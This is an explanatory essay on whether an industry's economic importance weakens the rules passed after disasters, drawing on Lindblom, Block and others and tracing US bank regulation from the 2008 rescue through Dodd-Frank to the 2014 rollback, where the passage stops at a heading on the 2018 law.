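# The economic importance of an industry as a brake on regulation after disasters

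## The claim and how the brake is supposed to work

When an industry causes a disaster, governments often respond with new rules for it. The United States passed a car safety law in 1966, and a banking law in 2010 after the financial crisis of 2008. The claim is that the strength of such rules depends partly on how much the economy relies on the industry. If an industry provides a large part of a country's growth, credit or stock market value, officials will hesitate to do anything that might shrink it, and the rules will be weaker than they would have been for a smaller industry that had done comparable harm. Banks after 2008 are the usual example. Governments rescued them because their collapse would have harmed the rest of the economy, and critics say the same dependence weakened the laws that followed. The claim is causal, so it rests on comparing the actual rules with those that would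 have been passed if the industry had mattered less to the economy.

Economic centrality means how much of a country's growth, investment, jobs, credit or stock market value depends on one industry. Analysts can measure it roughly, but influence is harder to measure. Political scientists divide influence into two kinds. A firm has structural power when government needs its investment, lending or jobs, so that officials take account of its interests whether or not it lobbies. Instrumental power is influence that a firm buys or builds outside its core business, by lobbying, donating to campaigns or hiring former officials. The claim that economic importance acts as a brake on regulation is mainly about structural power, because a central industry could in principle spend nothing on politics and still get gentle rules. Large industries usually have both kinds of power, which makes the claim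 hard to test. A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster, such as the crash of 2008, that pushes a problem onto the political agenda.

### Lindblom, Block and the investors' veto

The best-known version of the idea is the "privileged position of business", which the American political scientist Charles Lindblom described in *Politics and Markets* (1977). A 1978 review in the New York Review of Books identified three kinds of power in the book. Managers decide where to build plants, which technology to adopt and how much to invest, and consumers have only loose control over those choices. Governments want output to keep rising but have little power over the owners of capital, so they offer inducements such as subsidies, tariffs and tax rebates. Businesses also spend far more on politics than any other source. This political spending is instrumental power, while the first two kinds are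 structural power. Lindblom thought governments cannot radically displease business if the economy is to function, though he did not think business wins every negotiation.

Lindblom's 1982 article "The Market as Prison" explained why the pressure needs no organizing. According to the summary in Farrelly's *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (2007), many market reforms automatically trigger their own punishment, in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, or imposed the most stringent environmental rules available, employers would lay people off and some investors would leave. Party leaders know this, so they do not propose such reforms. Employers do not have to intend any retaliation, because they stop hiring for ordinary business reasons when workers cost too much.

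In a 1977 essay, which Jacobin has since reprinted as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, the sociologist Fred Block argued that officials protect investment because they need it, whatever their politics. Tax revenue, government borrowing and public support all depend on the state of the economy, since voters tend to remove a government that presides over a slump. Private investors largely determine the level of economic activity. Each of them judges the political climate along with wages and the size of the market, and Block called the sum of these judgments business confidence. When it falls, investment falls, so investors can in effect veto a policy without intending to. Block considered donations and lobbying secondary, "the icing on the cake". Many of his fellow Marxists explained pro-business policy by supposing that a far-sighted part of the capitalist class steers the state, but Block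 thought that capitalists mostly have no such overview.

To show how the veto can work without a conspiracy, Block described what tends to happen when a reforming left-wing government wins an election, with Chile under Salvador Allende as one model. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. The government can then drop its program or try to protect it with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. Those controls alarm domestic firms, which stop investing. Unemployment rises, goods run short, and the government falls or gives way.

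Block also named the conditions under which the veto fails, which may be the most useful part of the essay for understanding rules after disasters. In a major war, military production replaces private investment as the source of economic activity. In a deep depression, investment has already collapsed, so officials are less afraid of losing more of it, while the public demands action. Governments expand their powers in both cases. Once recovery begins, business confidence matters again, and officials give up some of the reforms while keeping others. Block's theory therefore implies fairly strong rules straight after a crash, followed by rollback, the weakening of a rule after its adoption.

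### From business as a whole to one industry

Lindblom and Block were writing about business in general. The claim about the brake concerns a single industry, so it also requires officials' worry to grow with the industry's share of the economy. To see why it might, take an invented example in which a proposed rule would lead firms in some sector to cut their investment by 10%. If the sector invests 2% of GDP a year, the cut equals 0.2% of GDP. If it invests 0.2%, the cut equals 0.02%. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, the larger cut is a tenth of annual growth, enough to come to a finance minister's attention. The smaller one would be less than the routine revisions to the statistics. Firms in both sectors are hurt equally in proportion to their size, but the political damage is ten times greater in the larger sector.

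The calculation leaves out, for example, that investors might put the money into another sector or that suppliers might cut back too. The 10% is also a forecast, and such forecasts often come from the industry itself.

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, built a mathematical model of the theory and concluded that it is false in a static sense. With suitable taxes and transfers in place, virtually any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment. Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, extended the argument to capital that can cross borders. They found that governments can collect substantial taxes on uninvested profits without reducing private investment, as long as those taxes are stable.

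In a simplified example, again with invented figures, an owner has 100 of profit and can spend it now, or invest it at 10% and spend 110 next year. If a 20% tax applies in both years to profits that owners take out to spend, the choice becomes 80 now or 88 next year. Waiting still earns 10%, so the tax makes the owner poorer without making investment less attractive. If there is no tax this year but everyone expects the 20% tax to start next year, the choice becomes 100 now or 88 next year, and the owner takes the money out. If r is the return on investment, t₀ this year's tax rate and t₁ next year's, each unit of spending that the owner gives up today yields (1 + r)(1 − t₁)/(1 − t₀) next year, which is simply 1 + r when the two tax rates are equal.

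This is why Przeworski and Wallerstein accepted that the state may still depend on capital in a dynamic sense. Some policies don't affect investment once they are in force but reduce it while investors are waiting for them. After a disaster, investors expect new rules long before anyone has drafted them, and lawmakers may then take years to settle the details. Officials who see investment fall in the meantime could easily blame the content of the rules when the cause is the anticipation.

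However, the model covers only taxes and transfers, and most rules after disasters are neither. A safety standard can raise the cost of every new product. A capital requirement, which sets the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners, can change the return on every loan. These costs do not cancel out when the rule is stable. Przeworski and Wallerstein showed that the investors' veto is far from absolute, but their result does not rule out this kind of brake.

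Block's own view had shifted by then. Block (1986), in *Political Choice and the Multiple "Logics" of Capital*, argued that firms usually act as though a policy's effects will be bad before they know what those effects are, and so help to make their forecast true. For example, firms that have warned that higher taxes will be inflationary can raise prices faster. Economic theory then makes the result look inevitable, although it is partly a political tactic. Block pointed out that regulation can also create industries, such as pollution control, and that American businesses condemned Roosevelt's New Deal almost unanimously although (in Block's reading) it laid the ground for the post-war boom. The constraint was real for weaker countries. France's Socialist government reversed many of its policies in the early 1980s after currency markets forced a series of devaluations. Block thought the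 United States was much less exposed, because foreign investors would still regard it as safer than most other places.

### Five mechanisms

The simplest mechanism, which Block's essay describes, is that officials fear lost growth. This mechanism leaves hardly any trace. According to YES! Magazine's *The Secret to Corporate Power*, most officials internalize the logic of business confidence so fully that they never discuss certain options. A historian looking for the influence of a central industry would then find a short list of proposals, but no defeated bill or angry letter.

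An explicit threat to cut lending or move abroad is easier to document. It works best where capital is mobile, and Farrelly notes that firms in a closed society could not move elsewhere. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees Lindblom's privileged position at work in Elon Musk's dealings with the government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a factory. But an industry's size does not by itself make the threat credible. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, treats structural power as a set of mutual dependencies. Countries with larger financial sectors paid for larger bank bailouts relative to GDP, yet the biggest American banks make most of their money in the United States and depend on the goodwill of its authorities. The threat's credibility depends on the firm's outside option, meaning what it can fall back on if it refuses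 a government's terms. HSBC, with large profits abroad, could turn down British bailout money in 2008.

Banks have another source of leverage that most industries lack. A bank is too big to fail when its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to rescue it. Macartney, Howarth and James (2020), in *Bank Power and Public Policy since the Financial Crisis*, suggest this status was arguably the main source of bank power when the financial crisis hit. It made borrowing cheaper for the largest banks, which helped them compete with smaller rivals.

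Voters may also own part of the industry. Many people hold shares through pension funds and retirement accounts, so a rule that lowers an industry's market value lowers their savings. If a new rule lowers an industry's share prices by 10%, a hypothetical saver with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the whole stock market loses $3,000 if the industry makes up 30% of the market, but only $300 if it makes up 3%. This is the most speculative of the five mechanisms, because voters must notice the loss, connect it to the rule and care about it more than about the disaster, and because wealthier households hold most of the shares in the United States.

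An industry's technical detail gives it a different kind of advantage. To write a workable rule, officials need to know how the products work, what a requirement would cost and how firms might get around it, and often the firms know best. A small, obscure industry can have the same advantage, so it has less to do with economic weight than people tend to assume. An industry can also benefit from technical difficulty without exerting any influence. Macartney and colleagues report work by Bart Stellinga on macroprudential policy, which aims to limit risks to the financial system as a whole. Stellinga attributed the weakness of the recommendations to the difficulty of identifying and measuring such risks as they build up, not to bank influence as such.

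The last mechanism concerns time. Salience, the attention an issue gets from the public and the press, peaks soon after a focusing event. While attention is high, consumer groups and other opponents of the industry are active, and politicians have to act in public. When it drops, decisions move to committees and agencies that few outsiders follow, and business does well through what Culpepper has called quiet politics, even though the industry's share of GDP may not have changed. Macartney and colleagues also describe a study by Giuseppe Montalbano that found a similar pattern in European finance. A coalition of large financial firms, central banks and the European Commission was quite effective while the agenda was being set, and slightly less effective as public attention grew later in the legislative process.

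Macartney and colleagues doubt that attention to banks will fade as neatly as this suggests. Voters in the countries that the crisis hurt most have grown angrier and elections less predictable, so the politics of finance has stayed noisy. They also point to Brexit, where the British government put leaving the EU's single market ahead of the financial industry's immediate economic concerns, even though the industry lobbied extensively and was about as important to Britain as any.

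### Why size might lead to stricter rules

A larger industry can also do more damage, which is a reason to regulate it more. Macartney and colleagues cite OECD estimates that output fell by a median of about 6% in the 19 member countries that the banking crisis hit directly, a loss that a collapse of the toy industry could not cause.

The invented example above changes once it includes the damage from disasters. Suppose the rule costs the large sector 0.2% of GDP every year, a disaster there would cost 6% of GDP, and the rule lowers the chance of one by five percentage points a year. On average the rule saves 0.3% of GDP a year, so it is worth having. If the rule's cost and the disaster's damage are both a tenth as large in the other sector, the rule costs 0.02% and saves 0.03%, so it is worth having there too. Size makes no difference when cost and damage change in the same proportion. If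 damage grows faster than the industry does, as is plausible where other firms depend on the industry for credit, the larger industry should face the stricter rule.

Centrality can act as a brake only if officials give more weight to lost investment than to preventing a crisis. There are reasons to expect this. Lost investment shows up within a year or two, and particular firms and workers will complain about it, whereas a crisis that never happens doesn't appear in any statistics. But a focusing event weakens this bias for a while, because everyone has just seen the damage. If the disaster is large enough to cause a slump, Block's exception also applies, and the threat of lower investment loses its force just as lawmakers are writing the rules.

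Britain after 2008 fits this opposite mechanism better than it fits the brake. According to Macartney and colleagues, David Howarth and Scott James found that a Conservative-led government with a tradition of deference to the City of London adopted the toughest structural reform of banks in Europe. The reform, ring-fencing, separates ordinary retail banking from riskier activities within the same group. Howarth and James attributed its adoption to timing, popular pressure, divisions among the banks and the banks' own conduct.

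### What would count as a weaker rule

Whether a rule is weak depends on what it is compared with. One way to judge is to compare it with the proposals made after the disaster. This is easy to do but can mislead. Some proposals are opening bids that nobody expects to pass, so a rule can fall short of them without being weak. A law could also pass unchanged and still be weak if officials had already ruled out the options that would alarm investors.

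Another way to judge a country's regulatory response is to compare it with what other countries did after the same event. The 2008 crisis is especially useful for this because it struck so many countries at once, but the results are inconsistent. Macartney and colleagues found that the European Union capped bankers' bonuses, while American reforms only delayed and restructured them. On the structure of banks, the United States was stricter. Its Volcker rule barred banks from trading with their own capital purely for their own profit, while a coalition of large banks and national authorities effectively vetoed similar reforms in Europe. Countries also differ in much besides the economic importance of their banks. Jo Ganderson attributed the difference between British and Dutch reforms to party systems. In this account, adversarial competition in Britain produced structural separation, while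 power-sharing in the Netherlands let the banks steer reform toward the milder subject of bank culture.

The remaining measure is how long a rule lasts. It suits Block's theory best because Block expected the investors' veto to return with recovery. But it takes years to apply, and governments also repeal rules for other reasons, sometimes because the rules do not work.

None of these yardsticks identifies a cause. Macartney and colleagues warn that scholars and commentators too readily treat outcomes an industry likes as evidence of regulatory capture, in which officials serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. A weak rule might reflect structural or instrumental power, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone. It might equally reflect a hard technical problem, or officials who wanted to look tough while leaving the system much as it was. Macartney and colleagues also take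 seriously the view that banks are just one interest group among many. On that view, we should expect a mixture of wins and losses, and no special theory is needed to explain it.

Likewise, an industry that loses may have had power and failed to use it well, or its firms may have wanted different things. A researcher has to look at how a rule came about: whether officials gave lost growth as their reason, whether they changed a draft before or after a threat, and who was still involved after public attention had moved on. It also helps to compare industries that have much of one kind of power and little of the other, such as one with great economic weight and few lobbyists, or one with a lot of political money and very little economic weight.

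## American banks: the 2008 rescue and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010

The six largest American banks (Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley) held assets equal to about 17% of GDP in the mid-1990s and about 63% by 2010. The estimate is by MIT economist Simon Johnson and Yale Law School researcher James Kwak, and appears in Americans for Financial Reform's *Summary of the SAFE Banking Act (a.k.a. Brown-Kaufman amendment)* (2010), a briefing from a coalition that campaigned for tighter banking rules. The ratio is a rough guide to how much of the country's credit depended on these six companies. It is not their share of national output, because it compares loans and securities accumulated over many years with one year's production.

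Smaller banks lost market share over the same period. HuffPost reported in May 2010 that twelve banks held half of the country's deposits, compared with 42 banks in 1998. It put the assets of the four largest at $7.4 trillion, about 45% of the banking system's total. The crisis added to this concentration, as JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch, and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia.

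### Why Congress rescued the banks

Banks lend mostly borrowed money, so a small loss can force a large cut in credit. A hypothetical bank might have $100 of loans, funded by $4 from its owners and $96 of borrowing. If $1 of loans goes bad, the owners have $3 left, and to restore the original ratio the bank must cut its loans by $24, from $99 to $75. When many banks do this at once, sound borrowers lose credit too, and the rush to sell assets pushes down prices and causes more losses.

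Mian, Sufi and Trebbi report in *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis* (2009) that the default rate on American mortgages rose from under 3% in 2005 to over 8% in 2008. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the government took over the insurer AIG the next day. On 17 September a few large money market funds, which savers treated almost like bank accounts, lost money.

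In a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010), Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota recalled that the Treasury secretary had asked his party's senators for $700 billion. The secretary warned that the economy could collapse completely without the money, and he wanted the three-page bill within three days. The banks were in danger of soon being unable to lend at all, so they did not have to threaten to withhold lending.

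The House of Representatives rejected the rescue bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the stock market had one of its largest one-day losses ever. On 3 October the House voted 263 to 171 for a revised version that raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 and added tax breaks. The bill was mainly meant to let the Treasury buy bad mortgage securities, but the Treasury used the money to buy shares in banks instead, including healthy banks that it pressed to accept the investment.

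### What predicted votes on the rescue

Mian and colleagues used these votes to estimate how the probability of a House member voting yes changed with the local mortgage default rate, the share of the district's workforce employed in finance, the member's ideology (measured by earlier votes), and the member's past donations from finance, insurance and real estate. Donations are a form of instrumental power and local jobs a form of structural power, so the study allows a rough comparison of the two.

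A member whose donations were one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) above average was about 6 percentage points more likely to vote yes. Finance jobs mattered about as much. Each additional percentage point of a district's workforce employed in finance went with a rise of about 3 points in the probability of a yes vote, or 6 to 7 points for one standard deviation, which was about 2 percentage points. The district's mortgage default rate made no detectable difference on 3 October, though it had predicted how Republicans voted that July on a bill to help homeowners.

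The estimate for donations is hard to interpret because an industry tends to give to politicians who already agree with it. Mian and colleagues therefore looked at members who were about to retire and had no more campaigns to fund. If donations only reflected existing agreement, they should have predicted these members' votes too, but the relationship was close to zero. This suggests that donations did change votes, though the result rests on a few dozen people at most and is significant only at the 10% level.

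The members who changed their votes provide better evidence for the claim about economic importance. Fifty-eight moved from no to yes between the two votes, and only one moved the other way. Among those who had voted no, each extra percentage point of local jobs in finance raised the probability of switching by about 6 points, while the effect of donations was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Democrats were more likely to switch if their districts had more households with incomes above $200,000, the people most exposed to the stock market. Share prices had just fallen, so this pattern gives some support to the otherwise speculative idea that voters' shareholdings protect an industry. However, the bill had also changed between the votes, and the extra tax breaks may have won some members over.

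Donations had almost no effect on the most conservative members of Congress, and Mian and colleagues concluded that a firm belief in limited government can withstand pressure even in a severe crisis. About 73% of Democrats voted for the rescue on 3 October, compared with 46% of Republicans.

A government could rescue the banks because the economy needed them and then regulate them severely for the same reason. Kwak made this point in 2010, arguing that stabilizing the system was the priority in early 2009 but that Congress was still free to fix it a year later.

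### What Congress enacted and what it left out

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act in July 2010. It is named after Senator Christopher Dodd and Representative Barney Frank, who chaired the two committees responsible for it. The act gave regulators the power to wind down a large failing financial firm without taxpayers' money, a power they had lacked when Lehman failed. It also created a council of regulators to watch for risks to the whole financial system. The council could place large firms other than banks under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The act also included the Volcker rule against banks trading for their own profit.

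The Dodd-Frank Act required much of the trade in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset or event, to move into clearinghouses and onto exchanges. A clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller and collects money from both in advance. AIG had sold huge amounts of one type of derivative, in effect insurance against borrowers' defaults, and could not pay when the claims came in.

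Congress also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Before 2010, seven agencies shared responsibility for protecting borrowers, and Senator Charles Schumer complained in the Senate debate that consumers lost whenever this duty conflicted with the health of the banks. Some of the worst mortgage lenders were not banks and had largely escaped federal supervision.

The law also had many omissions. Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018), in *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, cite limits on bank size, higher capital requirements and stricter "risk retention", which obliges a firm that packages loans for sale to keep some of the risk. Congress left these out of the law or regulators weakened them when they applied it. Kwak complained in May 2010 that the Senate's bill contained nothing of substance on bankers' pay and no hard capital requirements. Congress also postponed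 deciding the future of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies that the government had taken over in September 2008.

### The Brown-Kaufman amendment

Of the measures left out of the act, a limit on bank size bears most directly on economic centrality, because it would have reduced the banks' weight in the economy. Two Democratic senators, Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Ted Kaufman of Delaware, proposed it as an amendment to Dodd's bill. It would have barred any bank from holding more than 10% of the country's insured deposits. With GDP at roughly $14 trillion, it would also have capped a bank's other liabilities, including off-balance-sheet commitments, at 2% of GDP (about $280 billion). For large financial firms that did not own a bank, the cap on all liabilities was 3% of GDP (about $420 billion). The six largest banks would have had to shrink to roughly their size a decade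 earlier.

The amendment also set a leverage limit of 6%, requiring owners' money to equal at least 6% of a firm's assets. In the invented example above, a bank that began with $6 of owners' money and lost $1 would have to cut its loans by about $16, instead of $24, to restore its original ratio. The limit would have made each loss less damaging to borrowers, whatever the bank's size.

Brown argued that size made the largest banks dangerous and also gave them an unfair advantage. In a speech reported in American Banker's *Senate Rejects Measure to Cap Size of Banks*, he said the six could borrow at rates 0.8 percentage points below what regional banks paid. On $100 billion of borrowing, that saves $800 million a year. Kaufman thought the banks had become too large and complex for anyone to regulate successfully, so he wanted Congress to write the limits into law instead of relying on regulators'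 judgment. Supporters outside Congress included Paul Volcker, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, and the presidents of several regional Federal Reserve banks.

Only some of the opponents' reasons concerned growth. In PBS's *Summers*, an interview from April 2010, the White House economic adviser Lawrence Summers said that breaking up the banks would hurt their ability to serve large companies and damage American competitiveness. He thought it more important that smaller banks would be less diversified, so more of them would fail, and that many small failures at once might require more bailouts than a few large ones. He cited the small banks of the years before the Depression and the many small mortgage lenders that failed in the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. In *"Most Observers" Do Not Agree With Larry Summers on Banking*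 (2010), Simon Johnson replied that the White House had offered assertions without any data. Summers had also described the plan as breaking banks into "a lot of little pieces", which exaggerates a proposal that would have left them as large as they were around 2000.

Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, also feared that limits on size and trading would weaken American firms against foreign rivals, according to a report discussed in the Columbia Journalism Review. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that only four of the world's 50 largest banks were American, and that what mattered was how closely a bank was connected to others and how much risk it took. He thought the cap already in Dodd's bill, which limited any firm to 10% of total liabilities, was enough. Judd Gregg, a Republican from New Hampshire, objected to punishing success and asked whether McDonald's would be next.

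Dodd also spoke against the amendment, but his plainest appeal to economic dependence came in a related debate. John Ensign, a Nevada Republican, wanted to apply the same caps to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Dodd answered that 97% of mortgages were going through the two companies and that there was no housing market without them. He warned that if the Senate adopted the change, there would be an economic reaction by the next day that senators "won't want to believe". The Senate rejected Ensign's proposal by 59 to 35. Dodd was openly expressing the fear of lost investment that Block described, although the two companies were already under government control, so he was afraid of damaging something the economy needed rather than of offending its owners.

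On 6 May 2010 the Senate rejected the Brown-Kaufman amendment by 61 votes to 33. The only Republicans who voted for it were Ensign, Tom Coburn of Oklahoma and Richard Shelby of Alabama. The Democratic caucus split 30 to 28 in favor. The majority leader, Harry Reid, voted for the amendment, while Dodd, Schumer and Warner voted against it. If all 28 opponents in the caucus had voted for it, it would have had 61 votes.

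Calhoun (2010), in *Wall Street Reform*, matched the votes to donations from the six banks and their employees between 2004 and 2009. Democrats who voted no had received $85,496 on average, compared with $50,241 for those who voted yes. A few large recipients, such as Dodd with $279,050, raise the first average, but the medians calculated from the same data are further apart, at $70,250 and $34,150. Among the many exceptions, Reid had received $170,600 and voted yes, while Herb Kohl of Wisconsin had received nothing and voted no.

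Donations were also correlated with local economic interest. All six senators from New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, where finance is a major employer, voted no. They included Dodd, who had no campaign to fund because he had already announced that he would not run again. Calhoun's comparison of averages cannot separate the influence of donations from that of local jobs, and unlike Mian and colleagues, Calhoun did not try to separate them.

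The administration's position may have mattered more than either. *Wall Street CEOs Are Nuts* (Kwak, 2010) quotes a New York magazine report in which a senior Treasury official said of the amendment, "If we'd been for it, it probably would have happened." The report also said that Geithner's staff spent much of the Senate debate helping Dodd defeat or soften amendments from more progressive Democrats. Kwak concluded that the administration had used public anger until the bill was sure to pass, then quietly trimmed its boldest parts. The official may have exaggerated the administration's influence, especially since the amendment began as a long shot and lost by 28 votes. But if the official was right, nobody had to threaten the Treasury, because its leaders already believed that the country was better off with very large banks.

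That belief could be an effect of the banks' structural power, or simply a judgment about stability that happened to suit the banks. Summers's reasons support both readings, since competitiveness is an argument about growth and diversification is an argument about preventing the next crisis.

### Did withheld lending soften the law?

Young and colleagues have a stronger theory of how the banks got their way. In a capital strike, firms hold back investment and promise to resume it if the government changes its policies. This promise distinguishes a strike from an ordinary slump, in which firms invest less because they expect to sell less. Young and colleagues accept that market forces caused most of the collapse in investment in 2008, but argue that business could still offer to reinvest in exchange for concessions.

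According to an excerpt in YES! Magazine from a later book by Young and colleagues, Wall Street donations and warnings about disinvestment led Obama to appoint advisers and regulators acceptable to the banks. These officials gave the industry's lobbyists access to the negotiations and wrote first drafts much milder than his campaign speeches had suggested. They then took weak investment as a sign that business needed more confidence, so the slump strengthened the case for moderation. Young and colleagues concede that the banks "could not block reform altogether".

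Their main evidence is that corporations held idle money during mass unemployment. Jacobin's *How Capital Strikes Yanked Barack Obama's Presidency to the Right* (2020), also by the three of them, describes corporations hoarding trillions of dollars while 17% of workers were unemployed or underemployed in November 2010. That share was still almost 15% in January 2013.

But a shortage of customers could also explain why companies weren't investing. House prices had fallen 31% from their 2006 peak by the spring of 2009, and millions of households had lost income. A company that expects weak sales has no reason to build another factory, however much cash it holds and whatever it thinks of the president. If firms are on strike, investment should pick up once they get what they want, whereas a lack of customers should keep it low until households start spending again. By November 2010 the Senate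 had rejected the size caps and Obama had signed the milder law, yet underemployment remained very high. This fits the lack of customers better, though a defender of the strike theory could answer that business still had other demands, such as lower taxes.

*The Decline of Big-Bank Lending to Small Business* (Chen, Hanson and Stein, 2017) examines loans by Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. By 2010 these four banks were making new small-business loans at 41% of their 2006 level, compared with 66% for all other banks. To test whether the gap arose because the big four operated in places the recession hit hardest, the paper compares them with other banks lending in the same county, where local demand was the same. The gap was, if anything, slightly larger. Weak local demand therefore cannot explain why the largest banks cut back more than the rest, though it may explain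 part of the decline that all banks shared.

The big banks did hold back credit, but Chen and colleagues explained this without a political motive, such as offering to lend in return for a softer law. In their account, the four banks had suffered heavy losses on small-business loans, which they regarded as a sideline, and were struggling to fund themselves. After 2010 the banks were slow to return because they doubted their skill at this kind of lending. New rules, including extra capital requirements for the largest banks, may have added to their reluctance. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributed, and their data cover only small-business loans.

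They also found that the largest banks' retreat hurt counties where the big four had a large share of the market. Fewer businesses expanded there between 2006 and 2010, unemployment rose more and wages grew more slowly, so officials had good reason to care about these banks' lending. But smaller banks and other lenders gradually filled the gap, and unemployment in those counties was back to normal by 2014, although wages remained lower and credit more expensive. The government could hardly have done without the largest banks even briefly in September 2008, but much of the economy found substitutes over several years. A threat to withhold lending would therefore have been weaker in 2010 than the rescue suggests.

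The bargaining-chip version of the theory requires officials to have softened the law because investment was weak, whether or not any bank intended a strike. The public evidence that they did so is mixed. In the PBS interview, Summers responded to warnings from Republicans and Wall Street that new rules would lead to job losses. He said the White House was very mindful of lending and business confidence, but that nothing would hurt confidence more than leaving the financial system as it was. He was promoting a bill at the time and may have spoken differently in private. Still, his answer shows that an official who worries about investment can favor regulation if investors fear another crash more than new rules.

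### The widest reform since the 1930s

There is a strong case that the law was not a victory for the banks, despite the defeat of one amendment. Summers called the bill probably the most important expansion of regulatory authority since the invention of deposit insurance in the 1930s, and Obama and the Democrats made a similar boast. The journalist Matt Taibbi, in a piece carried by RealClearMarkets' *Finance Reform* (2010), retorted that this meant little when Congress had passed almost no financial reform since the Depression except to undo the earlier laws. His objection undersells the act, which subjected banks to a consumer regulator, new rules on derivatives and a procedure for closing them down.

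The banks' allies also lost some important votes. Shelby, who had voted to cap the size of banks, proposed replacing the consumer agency with a division inside an existing bank regulator. Other bank regulators could have blocked the division's rules, and it could not have examined any bank. The Senate rejected his proposal on the same day that it rejected Brown-Kaufman. On 20 May it passed the bill by 59 to 39. Kaufman thought the bill did too little about the largest banks, according to the University of Delaware Library's *Dodd-Frank*, but he voted for it.

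*Defeat of Brown-Kaufman Amendment is a Win for the Banks* (2010), by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, described the bill as still strong but said the biggest banks were working "day and night" to weaken it. Robert Kaiser, whose book *Act of Congress* follows the legislation from the crash to its signing, thought that Congress had overcome the pressure of special interests, according to The New Republic's *A Wasted Crisis?*. Bankers did not feel that they had won. In the New York magazine report that Kwak quoted, ten finance executives at a dinner described Obama as "anti-wealth" and "anti-capitalist". Kwak considered this absurd, given what they had escaped, and some of his readers suspected that the outrage was for show.

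Dodd-Frank was a broad law, and it passed while unemployment was still near 10%. This timing fits Block's expectation of fairly strong rules straight after a crash better than it fits the simple idea that an industry's economic importance holds back regulation. The case disproves the claim that economically central industries always escape serious regulation.

Congress accepted rules about how large banks should behave, who should supervise them and how they should fail, but it refused a rule that would have made them smaller. The banks therefore kept the economic importance that had obliged the government to rescue them. That importance may not be the only reason Congress refused, since serious people doubted that smaller banks would be safer. Six years after the act, Brookings (2016) was still setting out the arguments for and against breaking up the largest institutions, and the act's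 opponents were already working to loosen its rules.

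## American banks: how the rules were loosened from 2010 to 2026

In November 2010, four months after Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the Republicans won control of the House of Representatives. They passed several bills to weaken the act, often with the help of some Democrats, but most of these failed in the Senate, where Democrats kept their majority until the end of 2014. Block's theory predicts that rules will be loosened once the economy recovers, and the banks did win their main concessions in 2014, 2018 and 2026, all years of growth. But Republicans also held more power in those years than in 2010, so a change of party explains the timing equally well.

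### The swaps push-out rule

One section of Dodd-Frank, the swaps push-out rule, would have made banks move some of their riskier swaps into separate companies with their own capital. A swap is a derivative in which two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for one that moves with the market. The separate companies could not have used insured deposits or emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, so the public would have been less exposed to their losses. The banks objected because these companies would have paid more to borrow. Some officials who favored reform also disliked the rule because they feared trading would move to firms that nobody supervised closely.

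*How Much Can the U.S. Congress Resist Political Money?* (Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen, 2020) describes how bank lobbyists got rid of most of the rule in December 2014. They put the repeal into a bill that funded the federal government, so members of Congress could stop it only by voting against the budget. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, telephoned representatives to ask for their votes, while Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts came onto the House floor to urge Democrats to resist. The bill became law and also greatly raised the limits on donations to political parties.

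### Whether donations changed votes

Almost every Republican had opposed Dodd-Frank from the start, so Ferguson and colleagues focused on Democrats who had voted for the act and later sided with the banks. They followed these members through five House votes between October 2013 and January 2015, with 104 to 124 of them voting each time. In October 2013, 36 of 120 supported a separate bill to repeal the push-out rule, and 32 of 124 voted for the spending bill in December 2014. Only 3 of 121 supported a bill to weaken the consumer bureau. The banks found many more allies on the push-out rule, a technical question about derivatives, than on the bureau, whose purpose was easier for voters to understand.

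Democrats who voted for the December spending bill had received an average of about $336,000 from finance over the two-year election cycle, compared with $117,000 for those who voted against it. After adjusting for ideology, committee membership and whether a member was about to leave Congress, Ferguson and colleagues estimated that each extra $100,000 raised the odds of siding with the banks (the chance of doing so divided by the chance of not doing so) by 13.9%. For a Democrat with the average 26% chance of voting for the bill, another $100,000 would raise that chance to about 28%, and another $300,000 would raise it to about 34%, so most Democrats with that much more money would still have voted no.

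The December vote is a poor measure of opinion on the push-out rule, because members were voting on the entire budget. In a larger sample that included Republicans, the study counted 29 of 115 Republicans as voting against the banks, though probably few of them wanted stricter rules on derivatives. The October 2013 vote is a better measure, and even more Democrats defected then. More generally, the financial industry may have given the most money to members it already expected to win over. Ferguson and colleagues reduced this problem by studying only Democrats who had supported the act, but they still partly compare members who received a lot of money with others who received little.

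Ferguson and colleagues also found that members who were leaving Congress had almost three times the odds of siding with the banks. In December 2014, 10 of the 17 departing Democrats did so, compared with 22 of the other 107. Ferguson and colleagues suspected that some were hoping to impress future employers. Members who no longer had to face voters may also have felt free to vote for an unpopular measure. Mian and colleagues had found that donations did not predict how retiring members voted on the 2008 rescue, but Ferguson and colleagues objected that the earlier study had missed almost half of the industry's money. It counted about $50 million from finance and real estate for the 2007–08 election cycle, while they counted over $90 million.

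Ferguson and colleagues found that the number of finance jobs in a member's district made no difference when they analyzed both parties together. This is evidence against structural power, at least the kind that works through local employment. But their measure combined every type of financial firm, from insurers to the largest banks. A study of the next rollback separated banks by size and reached a different conclusion.

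### The 2018 law

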